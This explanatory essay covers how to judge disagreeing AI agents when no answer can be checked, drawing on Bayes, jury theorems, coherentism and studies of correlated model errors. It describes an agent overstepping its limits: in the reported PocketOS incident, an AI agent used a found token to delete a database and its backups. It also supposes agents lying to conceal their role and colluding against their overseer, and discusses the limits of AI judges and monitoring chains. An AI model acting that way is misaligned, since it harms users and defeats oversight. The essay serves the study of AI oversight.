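# Finding the truth when AI systems disagree and no answer can be checked

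## The problem and its basic terms

A person who puts one question to several artificial intelligence (AI) systems will sometimes get different answers. If the person can look up the right one, the disagreement matters little. If not, the person has to judge from the answers themselves, considering which systems agree, how often they agree, what each had read beforehand and whether any had a reason to mislead. A version of this problem is much older than AI. In what economists call the principal/agent problem, somebody delegates work and cannot fully observe how well, or how honestly, the other party does it.

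The problem is urgent now because people use AI systems to grade, monitor and summarise work that they cannot check themselves. Developers already use AI verdicts to compare models, supply the reward signal for training and filter machine-made training data, according to *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of AI systems that evaluate other AI systems. A wrong verdict in any of these uses can carry over into the next model.

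### The vanished records

Over one weekend, three AI agents, A, B and C, work on a small company's online booking system. (An AI agent is a system that receives a goal, plans the steps and carries them out with software tools.) On Monday the staff find that several hundred customer records are missing. The agents made dozens of changes, including change X, a nightly script that removes duplicate entries, and change Y, a move of the customer records to a new storage format. The owner asks each agent which change caused the loss. A and B name X, and C names Y. The activity logs were stored on the same disk as the records and are also gone.

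The owner is the *principal*, the person or organisation that asks the questions and must act on the answers. If X did the damage, the owner should stop the script before it runs again tonight. If Y did, stopping the script would achieve nothing, and the owner should reverse the storage move instead.

The three agents are the *sources*. A source is any AI system whose answer the principal receives. Each copy of a system counts as a separate source, no matter how similar the copies are.

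An *independent check* is a way to learn the right answer without relying on the sources themselves. If the company had a backup from Friday, an engineer could restore it on a spare machine, apply X alone and count the records. If agent B ran the same test, the owner would have only B's word for the result. Agents' explanations of their own actions have the same weakness. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a study of how people supervise AI agents, calls such explanations a poor substitute for proper records because they can be incomplete, deceptive or wrong in ways that are hard to detect. Surviving logs may not help much either, because they can be too long to read. The study cites a run in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of American presidents. A principal without time to read that much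 is, in practice, close to the owner's position.

An *answer key* is the list of right answers to a set of questions. Organisations often have a key for past cases but not for current ones. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, runs an automated reviewer over all proposed changes to its code. According to HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor*, the company reviewed earlier incidents on its website and found that the reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind them. Anthropic could calculate that share because it already knew which bugs had caused the incidents, but nobody yet has such a list for changes made today.

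The *consensus* is the answer that most or all of the sources give, whether or not it is true. Here it is X.

Two further terms describe how the sources' mistakes are related. Sources show *conditional independence* if, for any given truth, knowing one source's answer doesn't help the principal predict another's. The definition holds the truth fixed because competent agents often agree simply because each tends to find the real cause, and that kind of agreement is no reason for the principal to worry. Suppose that Y caused the loss and that A has wrongly named X. If the two agents make mistakes for unrelated reasons, A's mistake doesn't make B more likely to name X. If both relied on the same out-of-date comment in the code, it does, and conditional independence fails.

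A *shared error* is a mistake that several sources make together more often than conditional independence would predict. A single incident cannot establish one, because two unconnected agents will sometimes blame the same harmless change by coincidence. And if only X or Y could be to blame, any two wrong agents must give the same wrong answer. With one question and three answers, the owner cannot tell coincidence from a common cause.

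### What conflict and agreement rule out

B names X and C names Y. If exactly one change caused the loss, B and C cannot both be right, and the owner can know this without knowing anything about databases. A and B both name X, so they are either both right or both wrong, but their agreement doesn't show which. The cause may be X, Y, or a change that no agent mentioned.

*Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) points out that two experts who disagree on a test cannot both have full marks, whereas two who agree on every answer could have any mark from zero to full. The paper develops this into a logic of unsupervised evaluation, a set of rules for working out which scores are possible without an answer key. It acknowledges that this kind of logic can never detect when sources that agree are wrong.

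When agents conflict, at least one of them must be wrong, but any of the changes could still be the culprit. Corrada-Emmanuel compares alarms based on disagreement to smoke alarms, which cannot determine what is causing the trouble or how to fix it. An owner who had decided to act only if all the agents were right would at least know not to act.

Suppose the owner has three answers, two naming X and one naming Y. If X is the cause, one agent is wrong. If Y is, two are wrong, and if it was some other change, all three are. The owner can't tell from logic alone which of these is most likely. Anyone who prefers X because two agents named it is assuming something about how the agents come to be wrong, and the extra vote supports X only as far as that assumption is justified.

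### Why answers conflict

The owner would see the same pair of answers, X from B and Y from C, in several quite different situations.

C may have made an honest error, such as misreading the order in which the changes took effect. More answers or better sources can help, provided the new answers do not repeat C's mistake.

The agents may also have had different information. Perhaps C worked on the storage move and saw a warning there that A and B didn't. C's answer would then be the best informed, but a majority vote would reject it. Passi and Singh describe breakdowns of this sort among cooperating agents, in which one agent fails to request information it needs or passes on incomplete information. Asking more agents that lack the warning would only enlarge the wrong majority, so the remedy is to give all three agents the missing information and ask again.

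The question itself may be ambiguous. "Which change caused the loss?" sounds precise, but a real incident shows how loose it is. On 24 April 2026 an AI coding agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, a small firm that makes software for car-rental companies, along with its backups. The founder, Jer Crane, gave the account that underlies both Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* and The Indian Express' *‘No warning, no confirmation’*. In his telling, the agent ran into a credential mismatch, found an access token elsewhere in the system and used it to issue a deletion command. No prompt asked for confirmation, and no restriction limited what the token could do. One source might give the agent's guess as the cause and another the unrestricted token, and both would have a fair case. Crane himself declined to put it down to one bad agent. (When he asked the agent to explain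 itself, it produced a written confession. That too was an answer from a source, however convincing it looked.)

In the vanished-records case, X may have deleted the records while Y switched off a safeguard that would have blocked the deletion. B and C would then both be right, but about different questions, so their disagreement would not show that either was wrong. The owner should ask separately which command removed the records and what allowed it to run.

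Some questions have no single right answer, however carefully the principal words them. Corrada-Emmanuel points to MT-Bench, a public collection of AI answers that human experts compared in pairs. The experts agreed with one another about 80% of the time. Deciding whether their disagreements were mistakes or differences of taste takes knowledge of the subject, because counting agreements cannot distinguish the two.

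Finally, C may be lying. A lie here is an answer that departs from what the source's own information supports and is meant to mislead. C may have written the script in change X, have good evidence that the script did the damage, and name Y to hide its own role. Giving C more information would not help, because it already has good evidence of the cause. The owner has to make the lie harder to keep up, for example by questioning the agents separately about details, or reward honesty more.

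These remedies can interfere with one another, so their order matters. Letting the agents read one another's findings helps if they had different information. But it also shows a lying agent which accounts its story has to fit, and it makes any later agreement weaker evidence, since B may now name Y only because C did. Rewording the question should come first because it takes very little effort. The owner should also collect separate answers before any exchange, to keep a record of the original disagreement.

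### Why wrong answers match

Suppose now that Y did the damage, and that A and B are both wrong.

They may have made the same error because they are alike. If both run on the same underlying model, both may misjudge duplicate-removal scripts in the same way, and ten more copies would probably add ten more votes for X. Such errors can be very hard to see. In the laboratory where Passi and Singh did their fieldwork, a researcher described what can happen when an agent moves data between two programming languages, one of which counts from zero and the other from one. If the agent overlooks the difference, every label in the analysis shifts by one video frame. The code still runs without an error message, and the graph still looks plausible. Two agents that both overlook the difference could agree on the result to the last decimal place. The principal needs sources that differ in how their developers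 built and trained them.

Using sources that were built differently does not help if they have all read the same misleading material. For example, an old note in the project files may wrongly state that the script in change X deletes live customer entries. Agents from three rival companies could read that note and all name X. In this case the agents need different evidence. The owner can keep one agent from seeing the note, or ask each agent what its answer is based on and check whether they all relied on the same document.

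The remaining possibility is collusion, in which sources coordinate their answers against the principal's interest, with or without exchanging messages. The owner again receives two matching wrong answers, but the sources did not give them by mistake. Using different models and different documents may not help, because the sources are not reporting what they found. The owner would have to cut off their means of coordinating, or reward one of them for departing from the coordinated answer.

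False agreement is more dangerous than conflict in one respect, because nothing prompts the principal to look further. C's dissent gave the owner a reason to hesitate. If C had also named X, the owner would probably have stopped the script, left the storage move in place and considered the matter closed.

### Adding a judge

An obvious next step is to have a fourth AI system, D, read the three agents' explanations and decide between their answers. Researchers call this LLM-as-a-judge, after the large language models (LLMs) that chatbots run on. But if D rules for X, the owner has a fourth answer and still can't check any of them.

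D may well be useful, since it might notice a contradiction in C's account that the owner had missed. But in the basic form that *Agent-as-a-Judge* defines, a judge takes the item under review and any context supplied with it, and returns a verdict without looking for further evidence. D has only the three accounts and cannot recover the logs.

Paying for a stronger judge may not change much. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) varied what judges could see across seven public benchmarks, using three judges whose prices differed by a factor of ten or more. What the judge saw mattered more than which judge was used. In some tasks, a system's work got worse when it made revisions on the advice of a judge that lacked the relevant material. The tests used written text, and the size of the effect may not carry over to a broken database. It is still plausible that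 the owner should look for lost evidence before paying for a stronger judge.

Appointing a fifth system, E, to review D does not help either, because E's approval would be another unchecked answer that somebody would have to vouch for. Corrada-Emmanuel calls such sequences of reviewers "infinite monitoring chains". Such a chain stops only when someone reaches an independent check or makes an assumption about how often judges are wrong and whether they are wrong together.

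One advantage of the chain, which Corrada-Emmanuel also notes, is that the task gets simpler along the way. Finding out why records vanished is open-ended, but a judge comparing two explanations only has to prefer one or declare a tie. These simple verdicts are easy to tabulate over many cases, so a principal can study how the judges agree and disagree.

*Agent-as-a-Judge* concentrates on a different kind of judge, one that reaches its verdict through explicit checks, such as running tests. If Friday's backup were found after all, D could restore it, apply X and Y one at a time and count what was left. That count would be better evidence than any number of further opinions, provided the owner could read it directly from the machine instead of relying on D's report.

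## When agreement between sources is evidence of truth

In the vanished-records case, agents A and B blamed change X, and agent C blamed change Y. Given an assumption about the agents' errors, we can use Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability with new evidence, to calculate how much the second vote for X should change the probability that X was the cause.

### What each answer adds

For simplicity, suppose the owner knows that either X or Y caused the loss and at first thinks them equally likely. Each agent gives the right answer 70% of the time, whichever change caused the loss, and the agents are conditionally independent. The 70% is an assumption, since an owner without an answer key can't measure it directly.

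Bayes' rule is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds of X after an answer = odds of X before it × (chance of that answer if X is the cause ÷ chance of that answer if X is not the cause)

The quantity in brackets is the *likelihood ratio*. When A names X, the ratio is 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or about 2.33, so even odds rise to 2.33 to 1, a probability of 70%. Conditional independence means that B's answer has the same ratio even after the owner has heard A's, so it raises the odds to 5.44 to 1, or 84.5%. If C also named X, the odds would reach 12.7 to 1, or 92.7%.

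But C named Y, which divides the odds by 2.33 and leaves the owner at 70%, the same as A's answer alone would have. When sources are equally accurate, each vote for Y cancels a vote for X, so only the size of the lead matters.

Before any agent has answered, the chance that the majority will be right is 78.4%, because all three are right with probability 0.343 and exactly two with probability 0.441. That figure is an average over two situations. In 37% of cases the agents are unanimous, and they are right in 92.7% of those. In the other 63% they split, and the majority is right in 70% of those. An owner who sees a split should therefore use 70% rather than 78.4%.

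The starting odds matter too. An owner who at first gave X only a 10% chance would reach 59% after three agents in a row named it.

Now drop conditional independence. Half the time, the three agents merely repeat a single draw: there is really only one answer, with the usual 70% chance of being right, and all three agents give it. The other half of the time they answer independently. The agents are then unanimous and right with probability 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.343 = 0.5215, and unanimous and wrong with probability 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.027 = 0.1635. A unanimous answer is therefore right about 76% of the time, which is little better than one agent's word. (A split still leaves the owner at 70%, because agents that are repeating one draw never split.)

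### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet's 1785 theorem on majority voting assumes a question with two possible answers, one of them right, and voters who decide independently, each with the same probability p of being right. If p is above 1/2, the majority is more likely to be right as the number of voters grows, and the probability approaches 1. (The usual statement takes an odd number of voters, to avoid ties.) If each voter is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78.4% of the time with three voters, 83.7% with five and 92.2% with eleven.

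The proof adds two voters to an existing group. They can reverse the result only if the majority leads by a single vote, in which case the odds that the majority is wrong rather than right are 1 − p to p. The new voters correct a wrong majority if both vote right, which has probability p², and overturn a right one if both vote wrong, which has probability (1 − p)². The ratio of corrections to new errors is therefore (1 − p)p² to p(1 − p)², so corrections are more common exactly when p is above 1/2.

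When each voter's accuracy is below 1/2, the same argument shows that adding voters makes the majority less accurate, so the best group is a single voter. At 40% accuracy, a majority of three is right 35.2% of the time and a majority of eleven 24.7%. At 30%, a unanimous answer from three sources is right 7.3% of the time. A principal who knew the sources were this inaccurate could believe the opposite of their answer. But three sources at 30% are unanimous exactly as often as three at 70%, so the principal cannot tell from the amount of agreement which kind is answering.

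In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann argue that the jury theorem's two main premises, independence and competence (being right more often than not), are in tension. Voters who face the same question usually share evidence, so holding only the correct answer fixed does not make their votes independent. Holding the shared evidence fixed as well may restore independence. But if that evidence is misleading, most voters will probably be wrong, and competence fails.

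Suppose that on five questions in six the evidence is sound and each source is right 80% of the time, while on the sixth the evidence is misleading and each source is right only 20% of the time. Each source's overall accuracy is then 70%. A majority of three is right 76.4% of the time, and as the group grows the figure approaches 83.3%, because a huge group gets every question with sound evidence right and every other question wrong. Dietrich and Spiekermann accept that larger groups are more reliable, but they think the conclusion that huge groups are infallible comes from unjustified premises.

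The table gives the chance that a unanimous answer is right under the three assumptions used so far. In every column, each source is right 70% of the time overall.

| Sources, all agreeing | Conditionally independent | Repeating one draw half the time | Misled together on one question in six |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | 84.5% | 75.3% | 79.4% |
| 3 | 92.7% | 76.1% | 82.3% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 70.8% | 83.3% |

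When sources sometimes repeat a single answer instead of answering independently, ten matching answers are weaker evidence than three. Ten independent sources of this quality would all agree less than 3% of the time, so when all ten agree, they are almost always repeating one another.

### The effective number of sources

Some questions call for an estimate, such as how many records are missing, and the principal can average the answers. For averages there is a convenient formula for the loss from shared errors. Take n sources whose errors all have the same variance σ² (the average squared distance from the mean error), and let ρ be the correlation between any two sources' errors. The variance of the average is then

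(σ² ÷ n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

An average of m sources with uncorrelated errors would have variance σ² ÷ m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of sources:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

ρ measures how far two sources' errors move together. It is 0 if a high estimate from one gives no hint that the other is also too high, and 1 if their errors always rise and fall together. It doesn't measure how often the answers agree, since accurate sources agree by being right. With ρ at 0.5, three sources are worth 1.5 and ten are worth 1.8. However many the principal adds, they will never be worth more than 1 ÷ ρ, which here is 2.

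The formula leaves out any bias that all the agents share. If every agent mistakes 40 test accounts for customers, that mistake raises every estimate, and therefore the average, by 40. ρ could still be zero, because it describes only how errors vary around their mean.

The correlation between two sources does not determine the probability that a vote is right. One group of sources is misled together on one question in six, and another repeats a single draw 24% of the time. When each answer is scored as right or wrong, any two sources in either group have a correlation of 0.24. Yet ten unanimous answers would be right 83% of the time in the first group and 72% in the second. A principal who relies on votes needs to know how the errors arise as well as how strongly they are correlated.

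### Matching on one answer out of many

The agents made dozens of changes, so the owner's real question has more than two possible answers. Suppose there are ten candidates, all equally likely at the start, and two conditionally independent sources are each right 30% of the time. That would be worse than a coin flip on a two-way question, but with ten candidates it is three times the 10% accuracy of a random guess.

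If wrong answers are spread evenly, each of the nine wrong candidates gets 0.7 ÷ 9, or about 7.8%, of a source's answers. Both sources pick the right candidate with probability 0.3² = 0.09 and the same wrong one with probability 9 × 0.078² = 0.054. When they match, they are therefore right 0.09 ÷ 0.144 = 62% of the time. Each source is usually wrong, but an answer they share is more likely right than wrong because two wrong answers rarely match when there are nine to choose from. If a third source gave the same answer, the figure would rise to 86%.

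This result depends on the wrong answers being spread evenly. Suppose instead that the right candidate still gets 30% of all answers, but one wrong candidate gets 60%, perhaps because an old note in the project files points to it, and the other eight share the remaining 10%. Two sources still match on the right candidate with probability 0.09, but they match on the popular wrong one with probability 0.36. When they agree, they are right only about 20% of the time. A third agreeing source lowers that to 11%.

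With many options, adding sources can help even if each is right less than half the time, but the right answer has to be more popular than any single wrong one. If an owner could identify the tempting candidate and rule it out by other means, a match on any of the remaining nine would be right almost 99% of the time.

### Lewis, BonJour and the worthless witness

Philosophers have disputed these calculations as part of a larger debate over whether beliefs can justify one another simply by fitting together. Coherentists hold that they can, without a foundation of beliefs that are credible on their own. The fit between beliefs, or between reports, is called *coherence*, and the standard example is several witnesses giving the same account.

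In 1946, the American philosopher C. I. Lewis discussed unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. One report may do little to confirm the story, but Lewis argued that "on any other hypothesis than that of truth-telling, this agreement is highly unlikely", because a false witness has many other stories to choose from. The ten-candidate example supports him when wrong answers spread evenly. It also shows that his argument assumes no false story is much more tempting than the rest.

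Lewis thought each witness needed some initial credibility, however slight. The coherentist Laurence BonJour replied in 1985 that the witnesses only needed to be independent. He argued that if enough of them agreed, truth-telling would be the only explanation left, even if they were habitual liars.

*Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, Erik Olsson's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains why Lewis was right on the usual definitions, though Olsson is a party to the dispute. A report has no individual credibility if hearing it leaves the probability of the claim unchanged, which means its likelihood ratio is 1. If the reports are conditionally independent, the principal can multiply their ratios, and the product is still 1 however many reports there are. For example, if the principal starts at 50% on a two-way question, a hundred unanimous sources that are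 each right half the time leave the principal at 50%. Michael Huemer published the first argument of this kind in 1997, and Olsson gave a more general proof in 2002.

Many people will still feel that BonJour had a point. Roche's *Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement* explains why with a crime that has ten equally likely suspects. Twenty witnesses independently name Smith, and there is as much reason to think each of them a truth-teller as a liar. It seems absurd that the probability of Smith's guilt should stay at 10%, and in fact it rises, because each witness's word is worth something. A truth-teller always names the culprit, while a liar picks one of the nine innocent people at random, so each innocent person has a one in nine chance of being the one he accuses. A witness carries no weight only if he is nine times likelier to be a liar than a truth-teller. If the two are equally likely,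 one accusation raises the probability of Smith's guilt from 10% to 50%, and a second, independent one raises it to 90%.

So BonJour was right about some witnesses who are more often wrong than right, like the 30% sources above, but only because they do better than a random guess. If sources are right 5% of the time on a question with ten possible answers, a match would lower the probability that their answer is correct from 10% to about 2%.

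### Can a better fit make a story less likely?

Coherentists also want to say that, if witnesses have some credibility, a more coherent set of reports is more likely to be true. Philosophers call a measure of coherence with this property *truth conducive*. Peter Klein and Ted Warfield argued in 1994 that coherence is not truth conducive. A detective can often make a puzzling body of evidence coherent by adding a claim that explains it. But every new claim could be false, so the enlarged story is less probable than the smaller one.

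Merricks (1995), in *On Behalf of the Coherentist*, replied that a coherentist aims to hold true beliefs, not to hold a system free of false ones. Luc Bovens and Olsson found a more damaging fault. Klein and Warfield compared how probable the stories were before anyone had reported them, but the reports are evidence and belong in the calculation.

In the case of the vanished records, for example, suppose there is initially a 50% chance that X caused the loss and a 45% chance that X did so because of a faulty matching rule. Two agents, each 70% accurate, say that X was the cause, which raises the probability of that claim to 84.5%. A third agent of the same quality then investigates the matching rule and blames it. Given all three reports, the probability that X caused the loss because of the faulty rule is 88%, which is higher than the probability that X was the cause at all before the third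 report. An explanatory detail can therefore add support if a source reported it, whereas a detail that the owner had merely imagined would have lowered the odds.

### The impossibility results

Two later arguments take the reports into account and are harder to rebut. In *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, Bovens and Hartmann (2006) assume independent, partly reliable sources and compare two pairs of claims. Before any reports, the first pair has a 20% chance of both claims being true, a 70% chance of only one being true and a 10% chance of both being false. For the second pair, the chances are 10%, 10% and 80%. They define reliability as 1 minus the ratio of the chance that a source reports a claim if it is false to the chance that it reports the claim if it is true. On a question with two possible answers, a reliability of 0.9 corresponds to about 91% accuracy and 0.5 to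 about 67%.

If the reports have a reliability of 0.9, they make the second pair more probable, 85% against 74%. At 0.5, the first pair is more probable, 35% against 29%. So whichever pair a measure ranks as more coherent, that pair is less likely to be true at some level of reliability.

The comparison may be unfair, because the first pair started with twice the chance of being wholly true. Bovens and Hartmann concede that the problem disappears for pairs when both start with the same chance, but they show that it returns for sets of three claims. They give two such sets, each with a 5% chance of being wholly true at the start. When the sources are highly reliable, the first set is more likely than the second to be wholly true (65% to 61%), but when they are less reliable, it is less likely (15% to 17%). Bovens and Hartmann suspect that the mistake is to assume that any two sets can be ranked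 by coherence.

Full agreement might look like a safer case, since two sources that make the same claim fit together perfectly. Olsson (2005), in *The Impossibility of Coherence*, shows that it runs into the same trouble. In his model each of two witnesses is fully reliable with probability r. Otherwise the witness answers at random, with a chance of making the claim equal to its prior probability h. When both make the claim, its probability becomes

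(h + r(1 − h))² ÷ (h + r²(1 − h))

When r is 0.5, a claim that began at 10% rises to 93%, and one that began at 30% rises only to 89%. The less likely claim gains more because a witness answering at random would seldom have picked it, which is Lewis's point about the number of false stories. When r is 0.05, the claim that began at 10% reaches 21% and the one that began at 30% reaches 37%. If a measure scores either agreement as more coherent, then at one of these values of r the other agreement will leave its claim more probable. Olsson proves that this happens to any measure that distinguishes between agreements on claims with different priors. A measure that gives every full agreement the same score avoids this problem, but it cannot help anyone decide which agreement to trust.

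The impossibility results don't affect the figure of 92.7% for three independent sources, because the accuracy there was fixed in advance. They are a problem for a principal who hopes to judge answers by how well they fit together without knowing how good the sources are. Fit may still be a useful rough guide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports computer simulations by Staffan Angere in which the more coherent set was usually also the more probable one, on almost all the established measures.

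### Huemer's reply

Olsson holds that coherence can raise the probability of truth only if the sources are individually credible and collectively independent. Huemer helped establish this view but later argued that coherentists could reject its assumptions. In *Weak bayesian coherentism* (2007), he derives a condition under which two sources without individual credibility can still support what they both report. His *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?*, a summary of a 2011 paper, gives a simple condition of this kind, which is that once the first witness has made a claim, the second must be more likely to agree if the claim is true than if it is false.

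Huemer's condition is weaker than conditional independence. Agents that share a single draw half the time meet it, even though they are not conditionally independent. If A has named X, B will also name it 85% of the time when X is the cause and 65% of the time when it isn't. This partial dependence weakens B's agreement as evidence, but its likelihood ratio of 1.3 still raises the owner's confidence in X from 70% to 75.3%. If the agents always shared a single draw, B would name X whether or not it was the cause, and its answer would add no evidence.

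Huemer's more ambitious claim is that agreement between sources can be evidence even when neither source's answer is evidence alone. Suppose that if X is to blame, A and B either both name it or both fail to, with equal chances. If X is innocent, exactly one of them names it, and each is equally likely to be that one. A's answer alone is then no evidence, since A names X half the time whether or not X is to blame. But if both name X, it must be to blame. The same is true if neither names X, and Huemer accepts that coherentists would not want two witnesses' failure to accuse X to count as evidence against it.

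His solution is to redefine lack of credibility, so that a witness lacks it if his report has no effect *when the other witness fails to back it up*. For example, let both witnesses name X 40% of the time if it is guilty and 10% if it is innocent, and let each name it alone 20% of the time in either case. Starting from even odds, the probability that X is guilty rises to 80% if both name it, stays at 50% if only one does, and falls to 29% if neither does. But A's accusation, heard before B has answered, already raises the probability to 67%, so these witnesses are credible on Olsson's definition. This must happen whenever an unsupported accusation has no effect and a supported one raises the probability, because the effect of an accusation heard first is an average of the two.

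So the redefinition does not defend BonJour's claim about worthless witnesses in the sense that Lewis's defenders had in mind. The first version does, but it has to treat joint silence as an accusation. Huemer still finds coherentism implausible and claims only that probability theory alone does not refute it. The useful part of his reply for a principal is that agreement can be evidence even if wrong answers are not independent, as long as they coincide less readily than right ones. How much the errors of actual AI systems coincide has to be measured.

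Duddy (2013), in *Reconciling probability theory and coherentism*, finds another gap in the proof about worthless witnesses. The proof does not apply when testimonies also agree on incidental details. This fits the ten-candidate calculation. If two agents mention the same obscure file without being asked about it, they have matched on one of a great many possibilities, so coincidence is a less likely explanation.

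Huemer's remaining objection is to the assumption, shared by both impossibility results, that coherence depends only on what the reports claim. *Against Coherence* (Huemer 2006), a review of Olsson's book of the same name, compares several witnesses telling one improbable story with a single witness telling it several times. The claims are identical, but the single witness's repetition adds no evidence. Olsson replies in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that abandoning the assumption would remove one of coherence's clearest features. However coherence is defined, the objection is sound as a point about evidence. If agent A names X and then repeats its answer, the owner's confidence in X stays at 70%. If A and B each name X independently, it rises to 84.5%. A transcript showing only the two answers would look the same in both cases.

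## How often AI systems make the same mistakes

Suppose agents A and B ran on models from rival companies and never saw each other's notes. Both could still have wrongly blamed change X. Software engineers ran into this problem decades ago, when some tried to make critical programs safer by having several teams write the same program separately and taking a vote among the results. This method, *N-version programming*, depended on the teams making different mistakes. It was expensive, so it was used mostly for safety-critical systems, but Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with it again because language models have made programs much cheaper to write.

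### Difficulty as a common cause

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why working apart is not enough. Let θ(x) be the difficulty of question x, meaning the share of all the programs people might write for the job that would get x wrong. Draw two of those programs at random, each without regard to the other. On any one question, both fail with probability θ(x)², exactly as independence requires. To find how often both fail over all questions, average θ² across them. The average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance, so

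chance that both fail = p² + variance of θ

Here p is the average failure rate of one program, and the variance measures how much difficulty differs between questions. The variance is zero only if every question is equally difficult. Otherwise, two independently written programs will both fail on the same question with probability greater than p².

Suppose two sources each fail half the time on the same hard 20% of questions and never fail on the rest. Each source's overall failure rate, p, is then 10%. If their failures were independent, both would fail on 1% of questions. Instead, both fail on 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 5% of questions, which equals p² (0.01) plus the variance in the failure rate across questions (0.04). Once one source has failed, the question must be a hard one, so the other source's chance of failing is 50% rather than 10%.

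A vote gains nothing in this example. On a hard question, a majority of any odd number of sources is wrong half the time, just as one source is. Three sources, or three hundred, would therefore be wrong on 10% of all questions. (If three sources failed independently 10% of the time, their majority would be wrong on only 2.8%.)

The gap between the actual rate of joint failures and the rate expected under independence can be much larger when failures are rare. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an example in which a program fails 0.58% of the time and two programs fail together 0.37% of the time, about 110 times as often as they would if their failures were independent.

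This breaks conditional independence even if no source copies another. If the owner learned that C had misread the incident, they would have reason to think the incident was confusing and that A and B were more likely to have misread it too.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested directly whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system, which decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work and accepted a program only after it had passed 200 random tests. They then ran every program on a million more tests and compared its output with the output of a thoroughly tested reference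 program.

Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right 99% of the time. Given their individual failure rates, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 tests if their failures were independent. They failed together on 1,255 tests, including two on which eight programs failed. Separating the work between distant universities did not prevent this, since shared faults appeared in programs from both.

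About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles themselves, which isn't true when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one overlooked a case when checking whether three points lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson blamed gaps in the programmers' knowledge of geometry and numerical methods, not the specification, which an earlier project had debugged.

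Supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused some of them of misstating it. The original paper covered one small application. It rejected the assumption that the programs fail independently, but did not conclude that the method was useless. When the researchers grouped the programs in threes and let any two outvote the third, the groups were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs, according to Littlewood and colleagues. But some groups were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

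No more than eight of the 27 programs failed on any one test, so a majority vote of all 27 would have been right on all one million tests. Shared errors make a vote wrong when most of the voters make them, which can happen much more easily if the sources are often wrong.

### Two measures for language models

Eckhardt and Lee's formula counts two sources as failing together whenever both are wrong, even if their answers differ. In that case, the principal would at least see that the sources disagree.

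In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked only at multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong, and counted how often the models chose the same wrong option. Leaving out the questions both models got right keeps their accuracy from inflating the measured agreement. If models picked wrong answers at random, two models would match a third of the time on questions with four options.

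The measure doesn't reveal how often both models are wrong, which the principal also needs to know. If each of two sources is right with probability a, both are wrong with probability q, and their wrong answers match a fraction m of the time, then an answer they share is right with probability

(2a − 1 + q) ÷ (2a − 1 + q + mq)

Suppose two sources are each right 70% of the time on four-option questions. If they err independently and pick wrong answers at random, the chance that both are wrong (q) is 0.09, the chance that their wrong answers match (m) is one third, and a shared answer is right 94% of the time. If m rises to 0.6, a shared answer is right 90% of the time. If the sources also tend to fail on the same questions, so that q is 0.2, that falls to 83%.

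Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, devised a measure, κp, that covers all the questions. It starts from the probability that each model gives to every option. For each question, multiply the two models' probabilities for an option and add up the products over all the options. The average over all questions is the observed agreement, c_obs. The agreement to expect from accuracy alone is

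c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) × average of [1 ÷ (number of options − 1)]

where a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the two models give to the right option. Then

κp = (c_obs − c_exp) ÷ (1 − c_exp)

A κp of 0 means that two models agree as often as independent models of the same accuracy would, and 1 means complete agreement. For example, two models that are each right on 70% of four-option questions, and always fully confident, have an expected agreement of 0.49 + 0.03 = 0.52. If they actually agree on 76% of the questions, κp is 0.24 ÷ 0.48 = 0.5.

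An older measure, error consistency, counted two different wrong answers as agreement. κp corrects that, but its baseline assumes that all questions are equally hard and that wrong answers are spread evenly. In the example with 20% hard questions, κp would be 0.44 if every question had two options, even though neither source had influenced the other. A high κp therefore shows that errors coincide, but it doesn't identify the cause.

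Both measures also require an answer key, so a principal can calculate them only on old questions and must assume that the sources behave the same way on new ones.

### What the measurements found

Kim and colleagues used the published answers from two leaderboards, which rank models by their scores on standard tests. The first, run by the model-hosting company HuggingFace, covered 349 models and 12,032 questions. When two of these models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% if their errors had been random. The second, Stanford's Helm, covered 71 models and 14,042 questions. When two of its models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random errors.

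Using models from different companies reduced the overlap only somewhat. On HuggingFace, after allowing for accuracy and other features, models from the same company gave the same answer 6.6 percentage points more often when both were wrong, and models with the same basic architecture did so 7.6 points more often. But a typical pair with neither in common gave the same answer about 40% of the time when both were wrong. On Helm, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two. Comparing those two models' answers would therefore have exposed almost none of the errors on those questions.

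Accuracy mattered more on Helm. The researchers' statistical model implies that two AI models of average accuracy from different companies would give the same wrong answer on about 60% of the questions they both got wrong. If both were one standard deviation more accurate than average, the figure would be about 74%.

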